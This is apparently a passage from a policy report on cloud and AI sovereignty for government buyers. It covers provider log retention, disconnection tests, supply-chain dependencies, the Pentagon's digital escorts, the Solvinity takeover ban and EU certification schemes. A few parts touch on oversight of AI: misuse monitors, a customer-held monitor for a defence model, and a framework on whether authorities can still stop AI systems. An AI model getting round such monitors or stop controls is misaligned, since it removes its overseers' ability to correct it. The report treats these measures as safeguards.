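Providers also keep prompts to detect misuse by customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to retain all prompts and answers for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered", according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. Customers with such agreements had to accept the retention or do without the model.

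Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the company's reasons for retaining data on customers' requests. A skilled attacker can spread a cyberattack over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. A system that checks each request and then discards it would miss the pattern. Stolen customer passwords are also hard to detect without a record of normal use. Anthropic says it did not want the data for training.

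Many customers accepted this reasoning but still could not use the model. Banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see certain records, and they may have to notify clients and change contracts before another company can hold such data. Many customers also wanted their own cleared staff, not Anthropic's, to review suspicious cases. A ministry could raise the same objections, and it also has to consider that foreign authorities could legally order the provider to hand over the logs.

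In September Anthropic announced an alternative that would let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems would still analyse the logs but send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee would have to read them. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered models* says that the system will arrive in phases from autumn 2026 and that the standard rules otherwise apply, including to the newer Fable 5.2.

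The alternative changes who stores the logs, but Anthropic's software still has to read them. The supported cloud companies are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an American company would still hold a foreign ministry's logs. Encryption keys held outside that company's cloud would protect the stored copy, but not the text while Anthropic's systems analyse it.

In August, OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests without OpenAI retaining the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. Before accepting such a system, a buyer could ask exactly what the signal contains and how often the system sends it.

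The Pentagon's version of Claude has a monitor whose scores Anthropic cannot see, so safety monitoring does not always require the provider to receive data. But the provider must then trust the customer to act on the warnings. Anthropic may accept that for a defence ministry on a closed network but not for thousands of companies.

### What traffic monitoring can establish

Traffic monitoring is a good way to prove that a product sends data when it should not. The Dutch testers did not need to read any messages to show that Windows contacted Microsoft even with telemetry disabled. The destination alone can also be revealing, as when a word processor contacts a marketing company.

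A recording of network traffic can show that data is leaving the system, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing improper is leaving. Testers may be unable to decrypt the messages, and a program can hide extra data inside traffic that the customer expects. A three-day recording can also miss a report that the software sends only after a rare fault.

A buyer learns least from monitoring when the provider hosts the model. Prompts go to the provider's servers by design, and the provider then decides whether to store them, let staff read them or hand them to a government. Nas and Terra note that users cannot see Microsoft's logs on its cloud servers. A buyer's recording of a conversation would look the same whether the provider deleted the conversation at once or kept it for 30 days. To check, the buyer needs an audit of the provider's systems, and even that may not cover copies made under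 a secrecy order.

A model that runs on the ministry's own machines is much easier to monitor, because it doesn't need to contact its provider to answer a question. Any unexplained connection is therefore worth investigating, even if nobody can read what it carries. The ministry can also set its firewall to allow only approved connections. This is safer than blocking known telemetry addresses, such as the list BSI publishes for Windows, because a provider can add new ones.

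Blocking traffic can disable functions that the ministry wants. Until May 2019, organisations that chose the lowest telemetry setting in Windows 10 could not use Windows Update for Business, the service that manages their updates. Office sends data at every setting, including login and licence checks, so a firewall that blocks this data may stop staff from using the programs.

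## Hidden dependencies and disconnection tests

If a ministry blocks a product's outside connections and something stops working, the ministry has found a dependency, often one that no contract mentioned. A buyer can look for such dependencies by asking the provider for a list of components and suppliers. It can also run a disconnection test, which means cutting every link to the provider to see what still works and for how long.

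### Dependencies that buyers overlook

Many commercial programs must regularly check in with a licence server to keep running. Nvidia's software for sharing one processor among several virtual machines, for example, restricts performance if it cannot renew its licence. Customers can run the licence server on their own site, but the licences on it still come from Nvidia.

Identity services check who is logging in and what each person may do. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ordinary AWS regions rely on identity and control services in the United States, even for customers who use only European data centres. If the US services fail, each region can usually keep checking existing logins, but administrators may be unable to add a user or lock one out. In October 2025 a fault in AWS's Virginia data centres disrupted services outside the United States, including British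 banks and the British tax authority's website.

Machines prove their identity to one another with certificates, and every certificate has an expiry date. In December 2018 a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators. Millions of O2's customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day, although O2 had possession of the equipment and nothing in it was broken. Publicly trusted website certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days. A state can issue its own certificates for internal systems, but it has to set this up in advance.

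Programmers build most software from ready-made components downloaded from online package repositories. In 2016 a programmer removed an eleven-line component called left-pad from one such repository, and developers around the world could not build their programs. In 2019 GitHub, a code-hosting platform that Microsoft owns, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of American sanctions. Software that is already running usually keeps working when a repository becomes unavailable, so the operator may not notice the problem until it tries to repair the software or install it on a new server. AI systems have the same weakness if they fetch model files from an online library such as Hugging Face when they start.

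Spare parts matter more for AI than for most office computing, because AI processors run under heavy load and fail fairly often. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faults in their memory. At the same rate, the 64 processors that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3 would have about six such faults a year. A restart fixes some of them, but a ministry that cannot import replacements will slowly lose capacity.

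### What a bill of materials records

A bill of materials lists the components of software or an AI system, with their origins and versions. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. An entry for a hypothetical model might contain the following.

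| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Type | Machine-learning model |
| Name and version | letter-drafter 2.1 |
| Supplier | Example AI Ltd |
| Derived from | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (Meta) |
| Licence | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| Hash | 9f3c…71ab |
| Training data | Supplier's collection of official letters, unpublished |
| Depends on | model-server 0.9 |

A ministry learns from this entry that its "national" model is an adaptation of Meta's and comes with Meta's terms. It can use the hash to confirm that it received the right file. If someone discovers a serious flaw in model-server 0.9, the ministry can search its lists for that name. Many organisations had no such lists in December 2021, when a flaw emerged in the small logging component Log4j, and they spent weeks working out which of their products contained Log4j.

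Governments disagree about how much software suppliers should disclose. In August 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA proposed adding each component's hash and licence to the minimum contents of a software bill of materials. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew government-wide rules on evidence of software security and left each agency to decide what to ask its suppliers for. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, the components that the product uses directly, so it could omit Log4j, which was often several levels down.

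The supplier writes the list, and a reader may not notice what is missing. Scanning tools can find some undeclared components in the delivered files but are less useful for dependencies outside them. The sample entry has no line for a licence server, an identity service or a certificate's expiry date. CycloneDX can record outside services, but only the supplier knows all of them. Neither format was designed to record who provides overnight support or who is about to buy the supplier.

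The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, which draws on the Commission's own purchase of cloud services, tells buyers to examine the whole chain of subcontractors and suppliers, and to ask which country's law governs the packaging, distribution and updating of the software. The Commission asked bidders 43 questions in that purchase, 19 of them separately for every technical layer. Bidders supplied the answers themselves, and the Commission admits that evaluating them took significant effort. Even a thorough questionnaire works only if it covers the right things, as the US Defense Department discovered.

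### Engineers in China on Pentagon systems

For nearly a decade, Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department learned of this from ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, in July 2025. The systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

The department's rules allowed only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. Microsoft's support staff were spread around the world, so it hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, to enter the engineers' commands for them. An engineer in China would take on a repair request, meet an escort on a video call and send the commands, which the escort then entered into the government's cloud.

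Many escorts could not judge the commands they were entering. One staffing company offered pay starting at $18 an hour and mainly required a clearance, treating technical skills as desirable. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that escorts would not know if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He also said the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it reviewed requests internally. ProPublica reported no attack through this route, though an attack disguised as maintenance might have been hard to recognise.

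The case became public because a source told ProPublica reporter Renee Dudley about it, though she at first thought it sounded like a conspiracy theory. No audit or inspection had alerted the department's leaders to it. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, said he had not known about it and probably should have.

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that the company had submitted in February 2025. The plan stated, two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, that an escort accompanies "non-screened personnel" who need access, but it did not mention China or foreign engineers. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessment company it paid, but not directly to federal officials. Sherman called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". Microsoft was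 responsible for the omission, though a direct question would have helped. Because a buyer cannot list every arrangement it would object to, it would have been better to ask an open question, such as the country, employer and qualifications of everyone who can cause a command to run.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud in July 2025. In September the Pentagon banned the practice for all its cloud suppliers. It also required escorts to be technically qualified in the relevant system, and ordered companies to log every command and the country of origin of the person who gave it. A law that President Trump signed in December extended the ban to people in Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law also required a briefing to Congress on the changes by June 2026 and yearly briefings for the next three years. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered an investigation and an outside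 audit in the summer of 2025, but in December the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's question about their progress. Microsoft also confirmed that it used a similar arrangement in a separate cloud for other parts of the American government.

Other governments have less bargaining power than the Pentagon and may be relying on the same kind of supervision. The Commission's guidance assumes that hardware and software suppliers access the infrastructure only under the contractor's supervision. A European engineer watching a colleague in Seattle type can stop an obvious theft of files. Whether the engineer would recognise a harmful command depends on how well they know the provider's software, which the provider's own developers usually know best.

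### The sale of Solvinity

The Dutch government knew that Solvinity ran the platform beneath DigiD, the national login system, but it did not control who owned Solvinity. The Amsterdam-based company hosts DigiD, which 16.5 million people use to file taxes, see medical records and claim benefits. The government agency Logius keeps control of the DigiD application, its architecture and its security requirements, according to Computer Weekly's *US bid for Dutch ID infrastructure raises sovereignty concerns*.

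On 5 November 2025 a news report revealed that the American IT company Kyndryl planned to buy Solvinity, as the interior ministry recounts in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). Solvinity announced the deal two days later. Amsterdam had just chosen Solvinity in its first tender to include digital autonomy as a criterion, and had signed a €14 million contract with it and another partner. The city heard about the sale one day before the announcement, according to Techzine's *Kyndryl takeover of Solvinity leads to Dutch sovereignty scare*.

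Amsterdam's deputy mayor, Alexander Scholtes, told parliament that the city had thought it was getting "a nice Dutch company" in Solvinity. But a British private equity firm had owned most of Solvinity since 2014, as the lawyers Prompers and Coleman point out. Scholtes said that European procurement rules did not let the city choose a supplier based on its ownership. Checking ownership before signing would also not have revealed a later change of owner.

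The government's lawyers advised that Solvinity would be subject to some American laws if Kyndryl owned it. Kyndryl offered a Dutch board, a European data guardian and other safeguards, and said that nobody outside the EU would have the technical means to read customers' data or disable services. State secretary Willemijn Aerdts banned the takeover on 25 May 2026 after receiving serious indications that the companies were about to complete it (Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026)). She kept the detailed reasons confidential. The law firm Loyens & Loeff reports that the investment screening office feared American authorities could get sensitive information through Kyndryl.

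In July a Rotterdam court refused to suspend the ban, though it criticised Aerdts for withholding too much information and told her to consider milder measures. Kyndryl gave up the €100 million purchase in August, according to DutchNews' *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity* (2026). In October, after further research, the government rejected an objection from Solvinity and its owner. Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026) reported on 3 December that the company behind Solvinity had appealed.

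The ban prevented American ownership of Solvinity but did not make the government less dependent on the company. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts (Economische Zaken en Klimaat)*, told parliament that Solvinity's services were not unique and that several suppliers could provide them. Yet in May, Logius had extended its contract with Solvinity to August 2028 at the latest, because it could not complete a tender and a handover before the old contract was due to end in August 2026. The handover alone takes six to twelve months.

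Those months are a useful guide for any system a state might lose. If moving to a new supplier takes a year and a half, the state needs to know that the old system can run without its supplier for about that long, not just for a weekend.

### What providers say about a cut-off

AWS says it designed its European Sovereign Cloud to "continue operations indefinitely" if the connection to the rest of the world fails, with no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU. This is an unusually strong claim, and the engineering supports part of it. The cloud has its own billing, account and identity systems, according to AWS's *Design approach*, so it should not depend on American identity systems as ordinary AWS regions do. The Stack reported before the launch that AWS had also promised the cloud a separate European certificate authority.

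Turner, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, reports that AWS expects its European cloud to keep running if the United States imposes restrictions, as well as if cables break. When the service opened in January 2026, one commentator quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked what would prevent a remote kill switch, and whether the software relied on licences, updates or control systems that someone outside the EU could revoke. The source code that AWS keeps inside the European cloud would help with updates, but to run the service indefinitely, European staff would have to find and fix flaws in the code without their American colleagues.

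An advisory board of five EU citizens, two of them independent of Amazon, oversees the cloud's ability to operate alone. A large customer could reasonably ask the board when AWS last cut the connection, for how long, what was running at the time and who was watching.

Microsoft's Azure Local, in its disconnected mode, and the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud can both run with no outside connection. Daily use of such a system tests whether it needs the network, but not whether it could keep working without the next delivery of updates, renewed keys or parts.

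Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, runs Microsoft's technology for the German public sector with its own staff, much as Bleu and S3NS do in France. These clouds therefore need not stop at once if they lose contact with their American suppliers, but they depend on those suppliers for fixes. The Commission's guidance describes this situation in its definition of SEAL-2, the minimum level in its own cloud purchase. At this level, the service continues after a break with the underlying technology but "no longer has access to updates and security patches".

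A buyer who hears that a system can survive disconnection should find out what kind of evidence stands behind the statement.

| Evidence | What happens | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing claim | The provider describes its design | The provider intends the system to survive | Whether anyone has cut the link |
| Vendor demonstration | The provider disconnects a system that it has prepared | The design can work | Whether it works with the buyer's applications and settings |
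| Exercise watched by the customer | The provider or the buyer disconnects the buyer's own system, and the buyer's staff record what fails | This system survived these failures for this long | Longer periods and other failures |
| Real outage | Something fails without warning | How the system and its staff cope under pressure | Whether a different failure would end the same way |

Real outages often differ from the ones people rehearsed. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU had sanctioned the company. Staff lost their email and Teams accounts for about a week, until Nayara went to court and Microsoft restored them. The network worked throughout, so an exercise that only unplugged a cable would not have prepared Nayara for this. A thorough exercise would test both the loss of the network and the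 provider's withdrawal of accounts.

### Why surviving a day proves little

A one-day disconnection test would miss failures that appear only weeks or months after a supplier withdraws. Suppose a ministry loses its supplier at the start of a year. Everything works over the first weekend because the machines already hold the software, keys and licences they need. Some weeks later, a licence expires and one application stops. In spring, a server breaks down, and the replacement won't start because its installer needs components from a repository that no longer accepts the ministry's account. By late July, the last public certificate has expired, and citizens' browsers block the website.

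Missing patches are more dangerous because nothing visibly fails, while attackers learn from every fix that the provider releases to its other customers. A ministry with a good bill of materials can estimate this risk in advance by counting the serious flaws that became public in its components over the past six months. If it had been cut off during that time, it could not have fixed those flaws with the provider's patches.

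Engineers can find some expiry dates quickly by setting the clocks on a test copy a year ahead, as many organisations did before 2000. This won't reveal worn-out parts or a licence server that uses its own clock. To find those, the ministry needs an inventory or a long test.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, offer a precise way to say what control over an AI system should mean. Their subject is whether civilian authorities can still stop or restrict AI systems that other AI agents help to run, but their definitions also suit a disconnection test. They propose that the authorities specify six things in advance:

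- the function they must be able to perform, such as stopping or recovering a system
- the class of work it applies to
- the deadline by which it must take effect
- how long the effect must last
- which failures may happen together
- what independent evidence would show that it worked

A benefits office, for example, might set a target of restoring payment processing within four hours and keeping it running for ninety days without the provider's network, accounts or support staff. The office's own records would show whether it had succeeded. A target this specific is much harder to meet by accident than a promise of "resilience".

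Sahoo and Shenk also warn that a system that survives several failures one at a time may not survive them together. A ministry might cope without the provider's network because it can phone the provider's engineers, and cope without the engineers because it can look up answers in the provider's online manuals. A sanctions order could remove the network and the engineers at once. A backup is not independent if it relies on the same identity system, power supply, staff or provider as the main system, or if the provider can revoke any part of it. For example, two data centres run by different local companies would not be independent if officials needed the same Microsoft account to log in to both.

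Sahoo and Shenk propose these definitions and work through a small model by hand, without experiments. A ministry can use the definitions to decide what to test, but not to estimate how likely its system is to pass.

Few ministries would disconnect a live benefits system from its foreign provider for ninety days as a test. They could instead keep a second copy disconnected for months and have it process a sample of past cases, while the main system continues to receive updates. The staff running the copy should have to repair it without the provider's help, because otherwise the test would not show whether the system depends on the foreign engineers who normally fix it.

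## Sovereignty scores, certificates and audits

Few public buyers can inspect a supplier's source code or keep a second copy of a system disconnected for months. Most have to rely partly on someone else's score or certificate, so they need to know what the issuer examined. The EU has developed two such schemes. The European Commission uses one to compare bids for its own cloud contracts, and the other is in a bill that would apply to public bodies across the EU.

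### The Cloud Sovereignty Framework

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives.

| Objective | Example of what assessors examine |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Where the people with the final say over the service are based |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Whether laws such as the CLOUD Act could reach the data |
| Data and AI | Whether only the customer controls access to the encryption keys |
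| Operational | Whether European staff could run the service without the foreign vendor |
| Supply chain | Where the hardware, firmware and software come from |
| Technology | Whether the software uses open standards and licences |
| Security and compliance | Whether EU staff can develop and install patches on their own |
| Environmental sustainability | How efficiently the data centres use energy |

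For each objective, the assessors give the service a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- SEAL-0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and companies outside the EU still have exclusive control.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but foreign companies have indirect control and important dependencies remain.
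- SEAL-3: EU organisations have meaningful influence, and foreign control is marginal.
- SEAL-4: EU organisations have complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. This rule is sensible because a provider that cannot read a ministry's files may still be able to switch off the service. The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects any bid that falls below it on any objective. The buyer then calculates a weighted Sovereignty Score for each remaining bid, which counts towards that bid's quality mark.

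The level depends mainly on the services that the buyer considers critical. Under the European Commission's guidance, these should include at least computing, storage, networking, security and identity management. A weakness in a less important service may therefore lower the score but not the level. AI models are not on the Commission's minimum list, so a buyer that runs them for essential work would have to add them.

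### A high score that fails

The formula for the score is

score = sum of (points earned / maximum points) × weight

over the eight objectives. Suppose a European company writes its own software and employs only local staff, but keeps its customers' encryption keys. The weights below are the Commission's, and the results are invented.

| Objective | Weight | Share of points earned | Contribution to score | Level |
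|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | 90% | 13.5 | SEAL-3 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | SEAL-3 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | SEAL-1 |
| Operational | 15% | 90% | 13.5 | SEAL-3 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 85% | 17.0 | SEAL-3 |
| Technology | 15% | 90% | 13.5 | SEAL-3 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | SEAL-3 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 100% | 5.0 | SEAL-3 |
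| Overall | 100% | | 83.5 | SEAL-1 |

If the minimum is SEAL-2, the buyer has to reject this bid despite its score of 83.5. A rival that reaches SEAL-2 and earns 60% of the points on every objective scores only 60 but stays in the competition.

The score would be a poor guide without the minimum level, because a bidder with no points for data and AI could still reach 90. Full marks for environmental sustainability also count as much as half marks for legal protection, even though efficient cooling doesn't protect against foreign court orders.

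The Commission gave legal protection and security only 10% each because its tender already contained other safeguards in those areas. A ministry that copies these percentages into a tender without such safeguards would give foreign legal orders too little weight. The guidance comes with a calculator in which buyers can change the points for each answer.

### The tender of April 2026

The Commission first used the framework to buy cloud services for the EU's institutions and agencies, in a contract worth €180 million over six years. Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) names four winners. Three of them develop their own technology and reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership of Luxembourg's Post Telecom with the French companies OVHcloud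 and CleverCloud.

The fourth winner, a group led by the Belgian telecom company Proximus, reached only SEAL-2. Its partners include Mistral and S3NS, a cloud company that Thales controls. Only EU companies operate the group's service, but it runs on Google's technology. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) took the choice of Proximus as a signal that foreign technology can count as sovereign under strict enough governance. The Commission drew a similar but narrower conclusion, that such technology can meet the minimum.

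The announcement makes stronger claims than the framework supports. It describes SEAL-3 services as immune from supply-chain disruption by companies outside the EU, while the framework's own definition leaves those companies with marginal control. It also says that the winners "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party". That is plausible for an immediate shutdown, but the Proximus service would lose updates and security patches if Google withdrew. None of the four winners reached SEAL-4, the only level that requires European chips, so all would probably have trouble replacing their processors if the United States stopped exports.

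Buying from four companies gives the EU's institutions some protection that no single company's level reflects. If Google stopped supporting the Proximus service, the institutions could move their work to another of the four, as long as they had kept their applications portable.

### What the Commission learned

The Commission's guidance lists the reliance on bidders' own answers as one of two main weaknesses. The Commission wants to standardise the questions and the evidence that bidders must supply. This would make answers easier to compare, but it would not reveal a false answer backed by consistent paperwork. The framework lets assessors use supporting documents and public information but does not require them to test anything.

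The other weakness is that SEAL-4 requires an EU supply chain "from chips to software", which no provider of advanced AI can currently offer. The Commission suggests relaxing the level, at least temporarily, to distinguish better between providers, especially by how vulnerable they are to a hostile takeover. However, a service that runs on American processors could then carry the label "Full Digital Sovereignty", which would probably mislead a minister who read only the label.

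The European Commission's descriptions of the scheme are not entirely consistent. Its guidance refers to 43 questions, while its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), published at the same time, says the score uses 48 criteria. The original framework called SEAL-3 "Digital Resilience", but the guidance calls it "Technological Sovereignty". When a provider advertises a SEAL level, a buyer should ask who awarded it and which version of the framework they used. The Cloud Sovereignty Index's *Methodology*, for example, turns the same objectives and weights into a self-assessment.

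### The four levels in the proposed law

No law requires governments to use the Cloud Sovereignty Framework. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) would create a separate scheme that binds public bodies. The Commission justified the proposal partly by the fall in European providers' share of the EU cloud market, from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Three foreign companies hold over 70% of the market.

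The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define the four "Union assurance levels" that the bill would create. Every level requires the provider to have its legal base in the EU, and customers' data, including telemetry, must normally stay there.

| Level | Who assesses the service | Foreign control of the provider | Staff | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
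| 1 | The provider | Allowed | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Allowed |
| 2 | An independent auditor | Allowed if the provider shows that the foreign owner or state cannot get the data or disrupt the service | In the EU | Allowed, with code audits, blocks on harmful remote features and a migration plan |
| 3 | An independent auditor | Barred, except for approved countries | EU citizens in the EU | As at level 2 |
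| 4 | An independent auditor | Barred | EU citizens in the EU | Barred if a foreign company effectively controls its development |

At levels 1 to 3, a foreign-controlled provider must also show that no law in its home country makes it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had a rule on early reporting since 2021, so this condition could exclude Chinese-controlled providers even from level 1.

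These levels come from a different test than the SEAL levels with the same numbers, so a "level 3" service is not necessarily equivalent to a "SEAL-3" service. The annexes exclude hardware from the criteria, so a service running on American processors could reach level 4 but not SEAL-4.

Each member state would identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in areas such as defence, justice, energy and health, and decide whether they need level 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would use level 1. A body that had to change provider would have at most twelve months to do so. The handover alone could take that long for a system like the Dutch national login.

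A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no suitable recognised one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Article 30 does not define a disproportionate cost. Richard's figures for the extra cost of protected services in France suggest that public bodies will often have to consider whether the extra cost is disproportionate.

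### Auditors and inspectors

At level 1, a provider assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. It also sends its evidence to the national authority, unless it is a small or medium-sized company. Every member state automatically accepts statements from those companies.

For levels 2 to 4, the provider pays an independent auditor. Under Article 20, the auditor must not have sold the provider related services in the previous twelve months, and must not sell it any for twelve months afterwards. The auditor must not have audited the provider under the law in the previous ten years, and its fee must not depend on the result. The provider must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. If the auditor could not examine something, its report must explain why.

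These rules are stricter than those for Britain's Huawei evaluation centre, which Huawei owned and staffed. But the provider is still the auditor's customer. It must have the audit reviewed every year, by the same firm or another one. The ten-year rule applies to a new audit, and Article 20 does not limit how many of these reviews one firm can carry out, so an auditor could earn fees from the same provider for years after its first report.

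Article 21 requires the evidence to be relevant, sufficient, and reliable in the auditor's professional judgment. So two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same service, at least until the Commission sets more detailed methods, as the bill would allow.

The provider then sends the report, and all the evidence the auditor received, to the authority of the member state where the provider has its main establishment. This is a valuable safeguard because officials under CADA would hold the same evidence as the auditor, whereas Pentagon officials did not see what Microsoft had shown its assessor about the digital escorts. Officials would still have to notice what was missing from the evidence.

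The authority has 60 days to assess the application, and other member states have another 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides. The Commission would list recognised services in a public register and keep any withdrawal of recognition listed there for five years.

Only the national authority in a provider's home country could also demand information, search the provider's premises, copy records, question staff and impose fines. A ministry in Estonia that suspected a provider based in Ireland would depend on the Irish authority, which would have to respond within two months of a formal request from its Estonian counterpart. If the provider had an American parent company, neither authority could search the parent's offices.

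Between annual reviews, the provider must report any change that could affect its recognition. If it doesn't, the buyer may not learn of the change until the next review, and the provider may have released dozens of updates by then.

### Documents and technical tests

The third annex lists evidence that auditors should request for eleven criteria, which it labels A to K. Auditors may ask for more.

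| Main evidence | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Documents | A: legal base in the EU<br>D: staff citizenship<br>F: use of data to train foreign AI<br>G: foreign control |
| Documents, logs and system records | B: location of equipment and staff<br>C: location of data<br>H: support from within the EU<br>K: separation from foreign subsidiaries |
| A certificate from another assessment | E: cybersecurity |
| Test reports and access to source code | I: software supply chain<br>J: open-source software |

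Documents are good evidence for some of these criteria. A company register can show where a provider is legally based, and a lease and payroll records make it harder to pass off an empty office as a headquarters. To check where data is held, an auditor can examine access logs and data-flow diagrams. The provider produces both, so for independent evidence the auditor would need to record network traffic or inspect the systems directly.

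The most demanding technical evidence concerns remote features that could disrupt or tamper with the software. The provider must supply test plans and reports showing that nobody can use such features. It must also find and test an alternative to the foreign software and prepare a plan for switching. If no equivalent exists, the alternative must at least keep basic functions running.

The auditor must have the right to examine the source code. But the annex does not require anyone to check that the installed program was built from that code, a check that took Britain's Huawei inspectors years. If a joint venture runs Google's or Microsoft's software, the American company would probably also have to agree to the inspection.

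None of the eleven criteria requires a disconnection test. An auditor could ask for one, because the list is not exhaustive, but a provider could reach level 4 without anyone having cut its links to foreign suppliers. This is a serious omission for a scheme meant to protect continuity of service.

The Commission says in its explanation of the CADA bill that enforcement of data protection law led to "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". CADA could have the same result if auditors mostly collect contracts and policies, so its value will depend heavily on how often they ask for tests.

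### How far the schemes cover AI models

The Cloud and AI Development Act would assign assurance levels to cloud services, not to AI models. A hosted chatbot would probably count as a cloud service, but a model that a ministry downloads and runs on its own machines would not.

Criterion F, the main one that mentions AI, requires providers at levels 2 to 4 not to let foreign-operated AI systems train on data generated by using the service. The evidence includes contract clauses, data-flow diagrams, and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's version and training sources. An auditor could use these to check what the provider has promised to do with prompts, but would learn little about whether the model favours its maker's country or contains a backdoor.

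It is also unclear whether the ban on foreign-controlled software at level 4 would apply to a foreign model. The annexes use the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of software as computer code. A model's weights are numbers that code reads, so a provider could argue that the ban covers the program that runs the model but not the model itself. A state that wants a European model for sensitive work should require one in the tender.

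Article 32, which deals more directly with AI purchases, would require public bodies to give some credit in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems for contributing to Europe's cloud and AI industry, for example by using European software or hardware. This credit must not decide the contract, and it would reward European technology without testing who controls the system.

The Cloud Sovereignty Framework covers models somewhat better, though neither scheme tests how a model behaves. The framework's data and AI objective addresses where providers develop, train and host their models, and the guidance lists AI designed in the EU among the main requirements for SEAL-3.

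### The bill in late 2026

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the bill as in progress on 18 November. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow. By early December, a Parliament report had pushed back against the Commission's "AI first" approach, according to Cattan's *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (2026).

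The law would apply one year after it entered into force, and the Commission's budget assumes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. A government buying an AI system in 2026 therefore cannot ask for a CADA certificate. It can use the draft criteria as a list of questions, though Parliament and the member states may still change them.

### French and German criteria

France's SecNumCloud is already in use. An approved evaluator examines the service, and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI decides whether it qualifies. The 2022 version limits any single shareholder based outside the EU to 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together to 39%.

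CADA's test of foreign control is broader. Auditors would examine everyone with at least 5% of the shares or votes, as well as vetoes, rights to appoint directors, loans, and long supply contracts that give another company similar control over the provider. The French limits are easier to check and less open to dispute, but CADA's test is harder to evade, since a company with 10% of the shares and a veto can have more influence than one with 30% and no special rights.

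SecNumCloud allows foreign technology under French control. S3NS qualified in December 2025, and four months later the Commission rated the Proximus service that uses S3NS at SEAL-2. These results are compatible because SecNumCloud's rules on foreign law mainly protect the data and the operation of the service, while the SEAL rating also reflects dependence on Google's future updates. S3NS may be enough for a French ministry that needs secrecy, but a ministry that has to keep running after a long break with the United States would need more.

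Germany's BSI has the *Criteria Enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy* (C3A). According to arc42's *EU CSF*, these turn parts of the Commission's eight objectives into more detailed criteria. The added detail helps buyers because assessors can interpret an objective such as "operational sovereignty" differently. C3A can help a buyer write its own requirements, but SecNumCloud is more useful to a buyer who just wants to know whether a service qualifies.

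Under CADA, providers could use existing national certificates for criterion E until the EU has its own cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, which it has been preparing for years. A SecNumCloud certificate would probably meet that criterion, but the provider would still need a CADA audit for the other ten.

### Whether the bill would reduce dependence

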